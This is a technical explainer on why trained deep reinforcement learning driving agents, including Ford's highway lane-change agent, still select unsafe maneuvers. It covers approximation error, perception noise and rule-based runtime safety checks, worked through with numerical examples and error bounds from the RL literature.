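# Why trained reinforcement learning driving agents still choose unsafe actions, and how runtime checks catch them

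## How a learned driving agent turns sensor readings into maneuvers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network. Researchers and carmakers have applied the method to driving decisions, such as when to change lanes on a highway or when to cross a junction without traffic lights. The trained program, or agent, can drive well on average and still occasionally choose an unsafe maneuver, even after training has converged. Engineers usually attribute this to two causes, that the network only approximates how good each maneuver is and that it receives an imperfect description of traffic. To tell these causes apart, we need to know what the agent computes and what inputs it uses.

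### From sensors to steering

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides an automated vehicle's operation into sensing, planning and acting. The agent handles the planning stage.

Cameras record color and texture, lidar measures depth with laser light, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Perception software then finds the other road users in each frame, matches them from one frame to the next to estimate how fast each one is moving, and outputs a list of objects. In *PEM* (2023), a work on simulating perception errors, an entry may hold a class (vehicle, pedestrian), a box with a position, orientation and size, and a velocity.

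The policy, the rule that maps the agent's input to an action, works from a shortened version of that list. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) describes a highway agent, built at Ford, whose input is 27 numbers. Twenty-four give the relative distance and speed, lengthwise and sideways, of the six nearest cars, and the other three describe the motion and lane position of the agent's own car. The agent's neural network returns 12 numbers, one for each combination of four speed choices and three lane choices, and the agent takes the maneuver with the highest number.

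Conventional controllers turn the agent's choice, such as "brake and keep the lane", into commands that the brakes and steering can execute. *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) uses Ford's production adaptive cruise control, which computes an acceleration from the car's speed, the set speed, the gap to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap is changing. For a lane change, the software moves the target path over by one lane, and a steering controller brings the car onto it using lane markings from a front camera. The agent makes a new decision every second and a lane change takes about five seconds, so the agent can abort a lane change that has begun.

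The network and the controllers therefore both depend on perception. An incorrect distance estimate can cause the network to choose an unsuitable maneuver, and it can also cause the controllers to execute a (correctly chosen) maneuver poorly.

Some learned drivers are end-to-end systems, which replace this whole chain with a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and pedal commands. These systems have fewer parts, but Kapse notes that engineers find it harder to trace a bad decision to its origin. Without an object list to compare with the real road, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network detected the traffic incorrectly or chose the wrong maneuver.

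### One car ahead and four choices

Suppose the agent's car is 40 m behind another car in the same lane and closing at 10 m/s, with no room to change lanes. The car ahead holds its speed unless stated otherwise. Once a second, the agent can accelerate at 2 m/s², maintain speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake hard at 4 m/s², which are the values in Ford's simulator. Each second, the simulator reduces the gap by the current closing speed, then changes the closing speed by the chosen acceleration.

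After one second the gap is 30 m whatever the agent does, but its action changes the closing speed and therefore how much room remains.

| Action now | Closing speed after 1 s | Smallest gap if the car brakes hard from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 12 m/s | 6 m |
| Maintain speed | 10 m/s | 12 m |
| Brake | 8 m/s | 18 m |
| Brake hard | 6 m/s | 22 m |

The agent can still avoid a crash after any of the four actions. If it accelerates, however, the gap becomes 30 m and the closing speed 12 m/s, and only immediate hard braking will prevent a collision. If it accelerates a second time, the gap shrinks to 18 m and the closing speed rises to 14 m/s. Hard braking can then no longer prevent the crash, which happens between two and three seconds after the second decision to accelerate.

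An action is unsafe if, under stated assumptions about other traffic, it leads to a collision or to a state from which a collision can no longer be ruled out. The second acceleration is already unsafe when the agent chooses it, while the cars are still 30 m apart. If the driver ahead happens to speed up, the acceleration may have no consequence, and a count of crashes will miss it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that no action is absolutely safe, since a car boxed in on a busy highway cannot stop its neighbors from driving into it. A usable definition of safety therefore has to include assumptions about what other drivers might reasonably do. If the driver ahead brakes at 4 m/s² at the same moment as the agent's car brakes hard, the closing speed stays at 10 m/s, and at highway speeds the gap is gone in four seconds. Under that more cautious assumption, the car was already in danger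 before the agent chose an action.

### Rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this situation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, separates the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from the observation, which may leave things out. In the example the state includes the true gap and the true speeds, and strictly speaking also whatever bears on the next move of the driver ahead. The observation is the handful of numbers that perception delivers. (Such omissions, known as partial observability, raise mathematical problems of their own.)

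The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. Designers choose its formula, which has to balance safety against progress. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, trained agents to cross a junction without signals and subtracted points for straying from 5 m/s and for being near other vehicles. An agent loses 6 points per step for standing still. It loses about 1 point when another vehicle is 10 m away and about 385 when one is half a meter away, the distance below which the simulator counts a collision.

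The agent tries to maximize the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step until it arrives. Ford uses a factor of 0.9 with one-second steps, so a penalty ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its full value. Xie and Liu use 0.99 with quarter-second steps, so the same penalty counts for about 67%.

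A Q-value estimates the discounted total reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. In the running example, suppose the reward is −100 for a collision and 0 for everything else. At 30 m and 12 m/s, accelerating causes a crash on the third step, so its true value is −100 × 0.9², or −81. Hard braking has a true value of 0, so the value margin between the two actions is 81. The greedy choice is the action with the highest Q-value, which here is hard braking if the Q-values are correct.

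Back at 40 m, maintaining speed also has a value of 0, because an action's value is based on the agent acting well afterwards, which here means braking in time. A car that kept maintaining speed would hit the one ahead after four seconds.

### Learning the values

Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. Each step yields a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From it the algorithm forms a target,

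target = r + γ × (highest Q-value available in s′),

where γ is the discount factor, and shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) some way toward that target. The −100 for a crash thus first lowers the value of the last action before the impact. Over many repetitions it works its way back to the earlier acceleration that made the impact inevitable.

The algorithm's estimates would converge on the true values, under standard conditions, if it could keep a table with one entry for every state and action and visit each entry infinitely often. Traffic has too many possible states for this. Xie and Liu use 20 numbers to describe a junction with only five vehicles. With nine possible actions, dividing each number into ten levels would produce a table with 9 × 10²⁰ entries, and ten levels are far too coarse to distinguish a near miss from a crash. Their Q-learning agent trained on 160 million experiences,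 or about one for every five trillion entries. Many entries describe scenes that cannot occur, but excluding them would hardly make the table practical.

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns a Q-value for each action. Xie and Liu's network has about 73,000 adjustable weights. Adjusting them for one scene also changes the Q-values for other scenes. This lets the network produce plausible values for traffic it was not trained on, but it also prevents the values from being exact for every scene. The difference between an estimated Q-value and the true value is the approximation error.

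Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe two devices that make such training work much better. The algorithm stores past experiences and trains on random samples of them, and it computes targets with an older copy of the network that it refreshes only at intervals. Neither device removes a basic weakness: the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error there passes into the estimate for the present one. (Picking the highest of several noisy estimates also tends to push values upward, a bias known as overestimation.)

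The approximation lets the DQN choose actions quickly. As a reference, Xie and Liu ran a search method that optimizes the whole sequence of actions for one starting position. It took about 370 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.05 milliseconds for the DQN.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two widely used alternatives, adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. The policy network outputs a probability for each action or, for a quantity such as acceleration, the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent samples. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected outcome. PPO's critic estimates the value of a state, and SAC's estimates the Q-value of an action. These estimates can still be wrong. If the critic overestimates an action's value,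 the policy becomes more likely to choose that action, and the critic then trains on the resulting data. Xie and Liu suspect that this loop explains why training was unstable for an actor-critic agent related to SAC in their comparison.

### A wrong value or a wrong scene

In the earlier example, where the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 12 m/s, an agent can choose to accelerate for two different reasons.

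Even when perception reports the scene correctly, the network may estimate the value of accelerating as, say, −1 and that of hard braking as −3, when the true values are −81 and 0. Better sensors would not correct this approximation error.

Alternatively, perception may report a closing speed of 8 m/s when the true speed is 12 m/s. At the reported speed, accelerating is safe, because braking hard a second later would still keep the cars 4 m apart. The network's values can be accurate for the reported scene, and the car will still crash on the real road. This is perception error, which is any difference between the reported and actual traffic, including cars that perception misses or invents. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the perceived world as the real world plus an error term, which may be random jumps, measurement noise or a bounded bias.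 Only the random part, such as scatter in measured distance and speed, counts as perception noise. A radar that always overstates distance by two meters has a perception error but no noise.

The two errors can occur together. A falsely detected car or an impossible speed may give the network an input unlike anything in its training, and its value estimates may then be inaccurate even for the scene that input describes.

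Xie and Liu's junction test mostly isolates approximation error, because their simulator gives the agent exact positions and speeds. They trained the DQN five times and tested each trained agent from 4,000 starting positions. Of the 20,000 test runs, 79 ended in a collision. No collisions occurred when only one vehicle crossed the agent's path, but the collision rate was 1.06% when four vehicles did. The slow search method used the same reward and found a collision-free solution from every starting position, so the crashes were not caused by unavoidable collisions or a badly chosen reward.

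Another method in the comparison collided only once in 20,000 runs. Its network has hidden layers of the same size, but it learns from rewards totaled over complete simulated runs rather than from its own estimates. This suggests that the problem comes more from the learned targets than from the size of the network, although this method also used more than 200 times as much data. The simulation is also very simple, with vehicles treated as points and surrounding traffic moving at constant speed.

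On a real car, perception noise and function approximation error are present at the same time. In their 2022 chapter, Nageshrao and colleagues list both among the reasons a trained agent may recommend an unsafe maneuver. A reward that undervalues safety, or traffic unlike the training traffic, can also have this result.

Exploration during training also causes unsafe actions, which must be excluded before counting failures. An agent in training must try actions whose value it does not yet know. It usually does this through ε-greedy exploration, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. A random swerve into a barrier does not show what the agent has learned. In 2019, Nageshrao and colleagues treated collisions from exploration and unsafe choices after convergence as separate problems. A residual failure is an unsafe action that a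 trained agent chooses with exploration switched off. All 79 of the DQN's collisions occurred under these conditions.

All four of Xie and Liu's methods had collisions, so they recommend adding a safety mechanism when such an agent is deployed. A runtime check is a separate component that tests each action the agent proposes before the car carries it out. If the action fails, the check replaces it with a fallback, typically braking or staying in lane. Each replacement counts as one intervention.

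## Ford's highway experiment: unsafe choices that remained after training

In Ford's 2019 highway study, Nageshrao and colleagues gave the unsafe choices that remain after training as a reason for building a runtime check, and later as a possible explanation of their results. They describe a highway whose right lane is barricaded with concrete blocks. An agent that explores at random may have to hit the blocks several times before it learns to stay out of that lane. They argue that even after training there is a small probability that the agent will steer into the blocks, because the network only approximates the Q-values. They did not calculate that probability, but they measured how often the check intervened, which can differ a good deal from the number of unsafe choices.

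### A small network on a circular highway

A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each turns the agent's 27 inputs into 12 Q-values. The agent was trained with double deep Q-learning, a refinement introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues. The current network picks the best next action and the older copy estimates that action's value, which reduces overestimation.

The simulated road is a three-lane loop that stands in for an endless straight highway. At the start of each episode, the simulator places up to 30 cars at random within 250 m of the agent's car. These cars have different top speeds and sometimes change lanes at random, but they never rear-end a car in their own lane. An episode ends after 200 decisions, one per second, or at the first collision. Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The share of actions the agent took at random fell from 100% to 20% over the first 7,000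 episodes and then stayed at 20%.

The reward has three equally weighted parts, for speed, lane position and the gap to the car ahead. Each part ranges from 0 at best to nearly −1 at worst. With Ford's example values, a target speed of 30 m/s and a safe gap of 40 m, driving 5 m/s below the target lowers the reward by 0.92, and following at 30 m lowers it by 0.22. Even following at 4 m lowers it by only 0.96. These three parts alone would give the agent little reason to slow down by 5 m/s rather than tailgate. Ford therefore adds a collision penalty but does not state its size. The runtime check determines much of what the agent learns from this penalty.

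### The rule and its fallbacks

The check applies what the authors call a common-sense rule of the road. It takes the gap to another car, subtracts three seconds' worth of closing speed, and requires the result to exceed 15 m:

gap − 3 s × closing speed > 15 m.

A car that is closing at 10 m/s therefore needs a gap of more than 45 m. If the condition fails for the car ahead, and the agent's car is the faster of the two, the check replaces the agent's choice of acceleration or braking. It picks the fallback action from the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed:

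- above 3 s, maintain speed;
- above 2 s and up to 3 s, brake at 2 m/s²;
- at 2 s or less, brake hard at 4 m/s².

The check always rejects a lane change to the left from the leftmost lane or to the right from the rightmost lane. For any other lane change, it applies the 15 m condition to the car ahead and to the nearest cars in front and behind in the target lane. It keeps testing throughout the five-second maneuver. If the condition fails before the lane change starts, the car stays in its lane, and if it fails partway through, the car steers back.

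Taken literally, the rule for staying in lane depends only on the gap and the closing speed, not on the action the agent proposed. At a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the condition fails and the time to collision is 4 s, so the check would make the car hold its speed even if the agent proposed braking hard. The paper's pseudocode, however, tests the proposed action, and Ford's software may have let cautious proposals through. This difference affects how to interpret the number of interventions.

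### The running example with the check switched on

In the earlier example, a car is 40 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, with no room to change lanes. Its perception is accurate, and the car ahead holds its speed. Every second, the agent proposes to accelerate.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Gap − 3 s × closing speed | Time to collision | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 4 s | Maintain speed |
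| 1 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 0 m | 3 s | Brake |
| 2 s | 20 m | 8 m/s | −4 m | 2.5 s | Brake |
| 3 s | 12 m | 6 m/s | −6 m | 2 s | Brake hard |
| 4 s | 6 m | 2 m/s | 0 m | 3 s | Brake |
| 5 s | 4 m | 0 m/s | 4 m | none | None |

The check intervenes five times and prevents a crash. Without it, the agent would have hit the car ahead in the fourth second. But the cars still end up only 4 m apart, while hard braking from the start would have kept them at least 22 m apart.

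At five seconds the gap is still far below 15 m, but the agent's car is no longer faster than the one ahead, so the rule does not apply and the agent can accelerate again. If it does, the closing speed rises to 2 m/s, the check brakes hard, and the gap shrinks to 2 m before widening again. An agent that kept proposing to accelerate would stay between 2 m and 4 m behind the other car for as long as that car held its speed. At 30 m/s, a car covers 4 m in about an eighth of a second.

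The rule has this weakness because it relies on closing speed. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, point out that time to collision gives no warning when two cars drive close together at the same speed, although a crash becomes likely as soon as the leader brakes. Their check, for a car following another in a single lane, also monitors time headway, which is the distance between the cars divided by the following car's speed. It starts braking when the headway falls to 1.6 s and brakes fully at 0.5 s.

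Ford's fallback can also be too weak when the cars are closing fast. If another car cuts in 30 m ahead while traveling 12 m/s slower, only immediate hard braking can prevent a collision, as the first table of the running example showed. But the time to collision is 2.5 s, so the check triggers ordinary braking. It switches to hard braking one second later, but the gap still shrinks from 30 m to 18, 8, 2 and finally 0 m. The fallback is unsafe here even though perception is accurate and the other driver does nothing further.

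### Learning from crashes that did not happen

Ford used the check both during and after training. When the check rejects an action, the algorithm stores that action in a collision buffer with the penalty for a collision. The car carries out the fallback instead, and if no crash follows, the algorithm stores the fallback in a second buffer with the reward it earned. Each training batch mixes records from both buffers.

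The two kinds of record produce different targets. For an action the car carried out safely, the target is the usual one, which includes the network's own estimate for the next state. For a rejected action, the target is only the collision penalty, so errors in that estimate cannot affect it. The agent can also learn that an action is bad without crashing and starting a new episode.

The drawback is that the algorithm records a collision whenever the check rejects an action, whether or not one would have happened. In the running example, accelerating at 40 m is not yet unsafe, but the check rejects it and the network trains on it as if it had caused a crash. Ford's Q-values therefore reflect the check's rejections as well as real collisions. Even a network that reproduced its training targets perfectly would undervalue some harmless maneuvers.

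Nageshrao and colleagues found that an agent trained without the check never learned a decent policy over 200 iterations of the training algorithm and always ended up in a collision. With the check, the agent converged after nearly 2,000 episodes. It then lost an average of 0.025 in reward per decision, less than it would lose by driving 1 m/s away from the target speed. The researchers also compared its average speed with that of rule-based drivers, one of which used the check's own fallback rules plus an instruction to accelerate when the time to collision was long enough. The trained agent was faster until traffic became so dense that changing lanes no longer helped.

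Other agents have learned to drive without such a check, so the collisions in Ford's unchecked training do not show that one is always necessary. Xie and Liu's deep Q-network rarely collided at its junction. Kuutti and colleagues trained a car-following agent that crashed 30 times during unchecked training, then completed 120 test runs of up to five minutes each without a collision. But following one car in one lane is much easier than choosing lanes among 30 cars, and their agent learned by an actor-critic method.

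Kuutti and colleagues also made a comparison that Ford's study lacks. They tested every agent with the check off, so each had to rely on what it had learned. They also trained a smaller network, with a single hidden layer and deliberately poor settings. It crashed in all 120 test runs when trained without the check, and in none when trained with it. In the runs without crashes, its shortest headway was 0.79 s, compared with 1.69 s for the larger network trained the same way. The small network could therefore represent a policy that avoided collisions in these tests, but training without the check failed to find it. So a failure to learn safe driving is not good evidence that a network is too small to approximate the Q-values.

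Nageshrao and colleagues show that the check made training succeed. They give no collision count for the trained agent with the check switched off, so their results do not show how dangerous the agent would be on its own.

### Interventions that never reached zero

For the retraining experiment, Ford turned exploration off, left the check on, and compared two agents. One had fixed weights, and the other kept training at a lower learning rate as the check added newly rejected actions to the collision buffer. Over 30,000 episodes, the number of interventions stayed constant for the fixed agent and fell steadily for the retrained agent, but never reached zero.

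A decline like this is common when an agent trains together with a check. Nageshrao and colleagues report in their 2022 chapter that the rule-based check intervened less often and more mildly as training went on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes the same pattern for a drifting vehicle, where the check corrected the planned path heavily at first and much less toward the end.

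The interventions that remained are the closest the study comes to direct evidence that the trained agent still made unsafe choices. The authors write only that these interventions "may be due to" function approximation or to "rigid and static safety rules", and they leave the question to future work.

The plot also makes zero hard to reach because each point is a moving average over 10,000 episodes. The curve can touch zero only after 10,000 consecutive episodes without an intervention, or two million decisions at 200 per episode. An agent that triggered the check once in a million decisions would still keep the curve above zero. A longer run might have lowered the number further, and 30,000 episodes cannot show that it has a floor.

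### Approximation error or rigid rules

Approximation error is a plausible cause. An agent may seldom encounter a particular arrangement of six neighboring cars, so its Q-values for that scene may be poor. Retraining on rejected actions adds data about such scenes, which should gradually reduce interventions. However, interventions would decline in much the same way if the agent's original choices had been safe and retraining simply taught it to stay farther from the rule's threshold. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required comparing the network's Q-values with true values, or running the rejected actions in a copy of the simulation to see which ones led to a crash.

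The rule would also cause some interventions even if every Q-value were exact, because cars in Ford's simulator change lanes at random. Suppose a car moves into the lane 20 m ahead of the agent's car and travels 5 m/s slower. Subtracting three seconds of closing distance, or 15 m, leaves 5 m, so the condition fails. Under the literal reading of the in-lane rule, the check then intervenes whatever the agent proposes. If the software instead allowed proposals at least as cautious as the fallback, an agent with exact Q-values could avoid many of these interventions, and a larger share of the remaining ones would reflect the agent's own choices.

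Another possible cause, which the Ford paper does not list, is that an agent can come to depend on its check. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier control studies in which a policy that was unaware of the check kept attempting unsafe actions, and the vehicle or robot oscillated as the check repeatedly overrode it. The hovering at 2 m to 4 m in the running example is a simple case of this. The usual remedy, which the robotics study *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends, is to train the agent with the check it will use in operation, so that it learns to avoid needless overrides. Ford trained its agent this way and also penalized rejected actions, so dependence on the check is a less likely explanation for its results.

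For these reasons, the number of interventions is a poor estimate of the number of collisions avoided. The check rejects the acceleration at 40 m, even though it might not lead to a crash. The check can also miss real danger, so a collision may occur with few or no interventions. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) observed such collisions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, a follow-up study funded by Ford. They kept the rule but reduced the agent's inputs to 20 and its actions to 8. Over 3,000 evaluations after training, the policy with only the rule-based check still collided with other cars, and more often in denser traffic.

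Baheri and colleagues concluded that handwritten rules may be too weak for the variety of human driving and may also restrict the car more than necessary. They added a second network that predicts the next several states, and they penalized the agent during training if any predicted state broke the rule. This reduced collisions considerably but did not eliminate them.

The rule doesn't account for the possibility that the car ahead will brake. In a simulation from the 2022 chapter, the agent's car and another car are traveling at 70 mph when the agent begins a lane change. Two seconds later the other car brakes at 0.35 g, or about 3.4 m/s², which is gentler than the agent's own hard braking. The rule-based check reacts too late and the cars collide. Nageshrao and colleagues call such a check "brittle" because its designers wrote the rules with particular threats in mind and may have missed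 others. They replaced it with a check based on control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system within safe limits. The new check responded earlier in the same test.

A more cautious rule can account for the possibility that the leader will brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe distance as the gap at which the following car can still avoid a collision if the leader brakes as hard as it can, allowing for a reaction time. If both cars have equal brakes and travel at 30 m/s, and the reaction time is one second, the safe distance is 30 m. Ford's in-lane rule accepts any gap between the same two cars because neither is faster than the other. A stricter rule would intervene more often with the same agent, which is another reason not to treat the number of interventions as a property of the agent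 alone.

### How perception noise joined the list of causes

Nageshrao and colleagues name perception noise as a cause of unsafe choices in the 2022 chapter but not in the 2019 paper. They added it as a single phrase in the corresponding passage. They do not discuss noise again in the chapter, and they report no measurement of its effect.

The chapter also does not mention adding noise to any of its simulations, which include the original highway loop, several collision-avoidance scenes with a more realistic steering model, and new training runs with the replacement check. It describes the retraining experiment again and suggests the same two explanations for the remaining interventions, without mentioning noise.

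Perception noise cannot explain the interventions in Ford's experiment as described, because the simulator supplied the positions and speeds of the other cars. It is on the list because of engineering judgment about real vehicles, which may well be right, but a simulation with accurate inputs cannot test it. Researchers still use simulators this way. Yan and colleagues, for example, read the state of every vehicle directly from their simulator instead of detecting it with simulated radar or lidar.

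## Mathematical results on approximation error and the choice of action

Ford's experiment did not show whether approximation error caused the remaining interventions. Every trained network has some approximation error, and much of it is harmless. For example, an agent whose Q-values are all 10 points too high makes the same choices as an agent with perfect values. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, point out that a greedy agent uses Q-values only to compare actions. An error therefore matters only if it changes which action has the highest Q-value.

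### How large an error must be to change the choice

Suppose that every Q-value in a state is within ε of its true value, where ε is an error bound, not the exploration rate. In the worst case, the network underestimates the best action by ε and overestimates another by ε, which closes a margin of 2ε between their true values. The greedy action can therefore be wrong only where the margin between the best and second-best actions is at most 2ε, and one wrong choice loses at most 2ε in value. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proves this condition and constructs a case in which errors switch the choice at every margin below 2ε.

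In the running example, where the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 12 m/s, the margins are large. The reward is again −100 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action now | Outcome if the car brakes hard afterwards | True Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Crash on the third step | −81 |
| Maintain speed | Crash on the third step | −81 |
| Brake | Crash on the fourth step | −73 |
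| Brake hard | No crash | 0 |

The agent will choose hard braking as long as every estimate is within 36 points of the true value, on a scale from −100 to 0. An unsafe choice here therefore requires a large error. The hypothetical network described earlier, which rated accelerating at −1 and hard braking at −3, overestimated the value of accelerating by 80 points.

The margins are this large because the crash is certain. When a crash depends on another driver, the Q-value averages over what that driver might do. If accelerating causes a crash on the third step only when the car ahead brakes, and that happens 1% of the time, the possible crash lowers the Q-value of accelerating by 0.81 points instead of 81. An error of about 0.4 points on each action is then enough to cancel that difference. A reward for speed could also outweigh the 0.81 points, and then even an agent with perfect Q-values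 would accelerate.

Margins also depend on how often the agent decides. A brief action has little effect on what follows, and *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) notes that the differences between Q-values shrink in proportion to the time step. Wiltzer, Bellemare and Meger (2024) report in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods struggle to estimate action values when the agent decides at high frequency. An agent that decides ten times a second can usually correct a poor choice a tenth of a second later, so most of its margins are tiny, but ten poor choices in a row can do as much harm as one that lasts a second.

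An agent that can pick any braking force has almost no margin between the best action and the next best, because forces close to the best one are nearly as good. Wang and colleagues therefore study how quickly value falls as the action moves away from the best one. In the running example, the car avoids the crash if it brakes at more than 2 m/s² in the first second and brakes hard afterwards. It can still avoid the crash if an error lowers the first command from 4 to 3.5 m/s², but not if the error lowers it to 2 m/s².

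### The bound on lost return

One wrong choice reduces the return by at most 2ε, but the agent keeps making choices, so the losses can add up. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) bounded the total loss, tightening an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. They define the loss in a state as the return of the best possible policy from there minus the return that the greedy agent gets. They assume that the Q-values are within ε of the truth in every state, and consider the state where the loss is largest. Here, L is this largest loss, a is the best action in that state, and b is the agent's choice.

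1. The agent chose b, so the estimate for b is at least as high as the estimate for a.
2. Both estimates are within ε of the truth, so the true Q-value of b is at most 2ε below that of a.
3. The true Q-value of b assumes perfect choices afterwards, which this agent may not make. From the next state on it loses at most L more, since no state has a larger loss. Discounting reduces this to γL.
4. Therefore L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

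The loss is at most 20ε with Ford's discount factor of 0.9 and at most 200ε with the 0.99 that Xie and Liu use.

Some agents instead estimate the value of each state, then calculate the value of each action from known rewards and a model of the traffic. Only the next state's value contains error, and discounting reduces that error to γε. Replacing ε with γε gives a limit of 2γε / (1 − γ), or 18ε at a discount factor of 0.9. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same limit for agents that weigh risk as well as average return.

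The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe the limit as quite likely loose, but some tasks do reach it. *Action gap in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of seminar slides, gives an example with two states. The agent can stay in the first state and earn ε per step, or move to the second and earn 2ε per step. It overrates the first state by ε and underrates the second by ε, so it stays where it is. At a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 10ε in total. If staying paid only slightly more than 0.2ε per step, the agent would still stay, and it would lose almost 18ε, which is the limit. The total loss is much larger than ε because the agent repeats the same small mistake at every step.

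### What the bound leaves open

The bound depends on the largest error in any state, but training reduces the average squared error over sampled records. Suppose a network is exactly right except on one record in 100,000, where it is wrong by 80 points. Its mean squared error is 80² / 100,000, or 0.064, which corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of a point. But the bound has to use ε = 80, which limits the loss to 1,600 points. That limit is uninformative because the loss in this task can't exceed 100 points.

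Calculating ε requires knowing the true values. Singh and Yee instead use δ, the largest difference between any state's estimated value and the one-step target computed from the same estimates. The error ε is at most δ / (1 − γ), so the 18ε limit becomes 180δ. Calculating δ still requires checking every state, and a test drive covers only some of them.

The bound also concerns return, which combines collisions with everything else the reward measures. If one in 100,000 of an agent's choices makes a crash certain and loses 81 points, its reward falls by an average of 0.0008 per decision. Ford's trained agent lost about 30 times as much, 0.025 per decision, so a collision rate like this would barely show in its average reward (assuming a collision penalty of 100 on Ford's scale). Singh and Yee warn that a small loss does not necessarily mean the agent came close to succeeding. If the reward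 for reaching a goal is heavily discounted, an agent that never reaches it may lose very little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists risky behavior hidden by an average return among the visible symptoms of faulty learning.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* explains why agents with inaccurate Q-values often perform well. It shows that lost return can shrink faster than the error does. The agent chooses wrongly only where the margin is at most 2ε, and each wrong choice loses at most 2ε. If halving ε also halves the share of states with such small margins, the average loss per choice falls to a quarter. Wang and colleagues add that errors in rarely visited states hardly affect the average. However, both results concern average performance, and a competent driving agent has its crashes in rarely visited states.

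According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), most of the damage occurs where the margin between two actions is about as large as the error. Confusing nearly equal actions does little harm, and random error seldom reverses a large margin. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to cause an obvious blunder such as the second acceleration in the running example. However, the paper notes that a clearly worse action can look best if it leads to states whose values are strongly biased, because learning passes that bias back to the action.

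### Overestimation and how it spreads

Q-learning creates such a bias by itself through the overestimation mentioned earlier. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the size of this overestimation for n equally good actions whose estimated values have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε.

First rescale the errors so that they run from 0 to 1. The probability that a single error lies below some number y is then y, and the probability that all n do is yⁿ. The largest error therefore has the probability density n·yⁿ⁻¹, and multiplying this by y and integrating from 0 to 1 gives an average of n / (n + 1). Converting back to the original scale gives

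average of the largest error = 2ε × n / (n + 1) − ε = ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the 12 action estimates for Ford's agent is too high by an average of 11/13 of ε, or about 0.85ε. The target multiplies the highest estimate by the discount factor, which reduces the overestimate to about 0.76ε.

This is the largest average bias that such errors can produce, and it disappears when the best action's true Q-value exceeds all others by more than 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz expected a strong effect in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a weak one in board games, where few are. Actions also have similar values on an open highway and in a scene where a crash has become inevitable. After the second acceleration in the running example, the gap is 18 m and the closing speed is 14 m/s. All four actions end in a crash on the second step,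 so each has a true Q-value of −90. The highest of the four estimates is too high by 0.6ε on average, which makes the acceleration that led there look 0.54ε better than it was.

The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if all actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but are not all zero, the highest estimate must exceed the true value. With 12 actions, the excess is at least 30% of the root-mean-square error.

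Bootstrapping, the use of the network's own estimates in its training targets, passes this bias from each state to the one before it. If every state on a route adds 0.76ε, the bias grows until discounting limits it to 0.76ε / (1 − 0.9), or 7.6ε. The same bias on every action in every state would be harmless because it would not change the ranking. In practice the bias differs between states, and van Hasselt and colleagues argue that bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. Suppose ε is 2 points in ordinary traffic and 40 points in an unusual scene, with 12 equally good actions in both. A single update then adds about 1.5 points of bias in ordinary traffic and about 30 in the unusual scene, so maneuvers that lead into unfamiliar situations look better than they are.

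Thrun and Schwartz also estimated when this would stop an agent from learning the best route. In a task with five actions, 60 steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, they expected failure unless ε was below about 0.0094, which is under 1% of the reward. In their robot simulations, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Driving agents usually receive rewards at every step, so the 1% figure does not apply to them directly.

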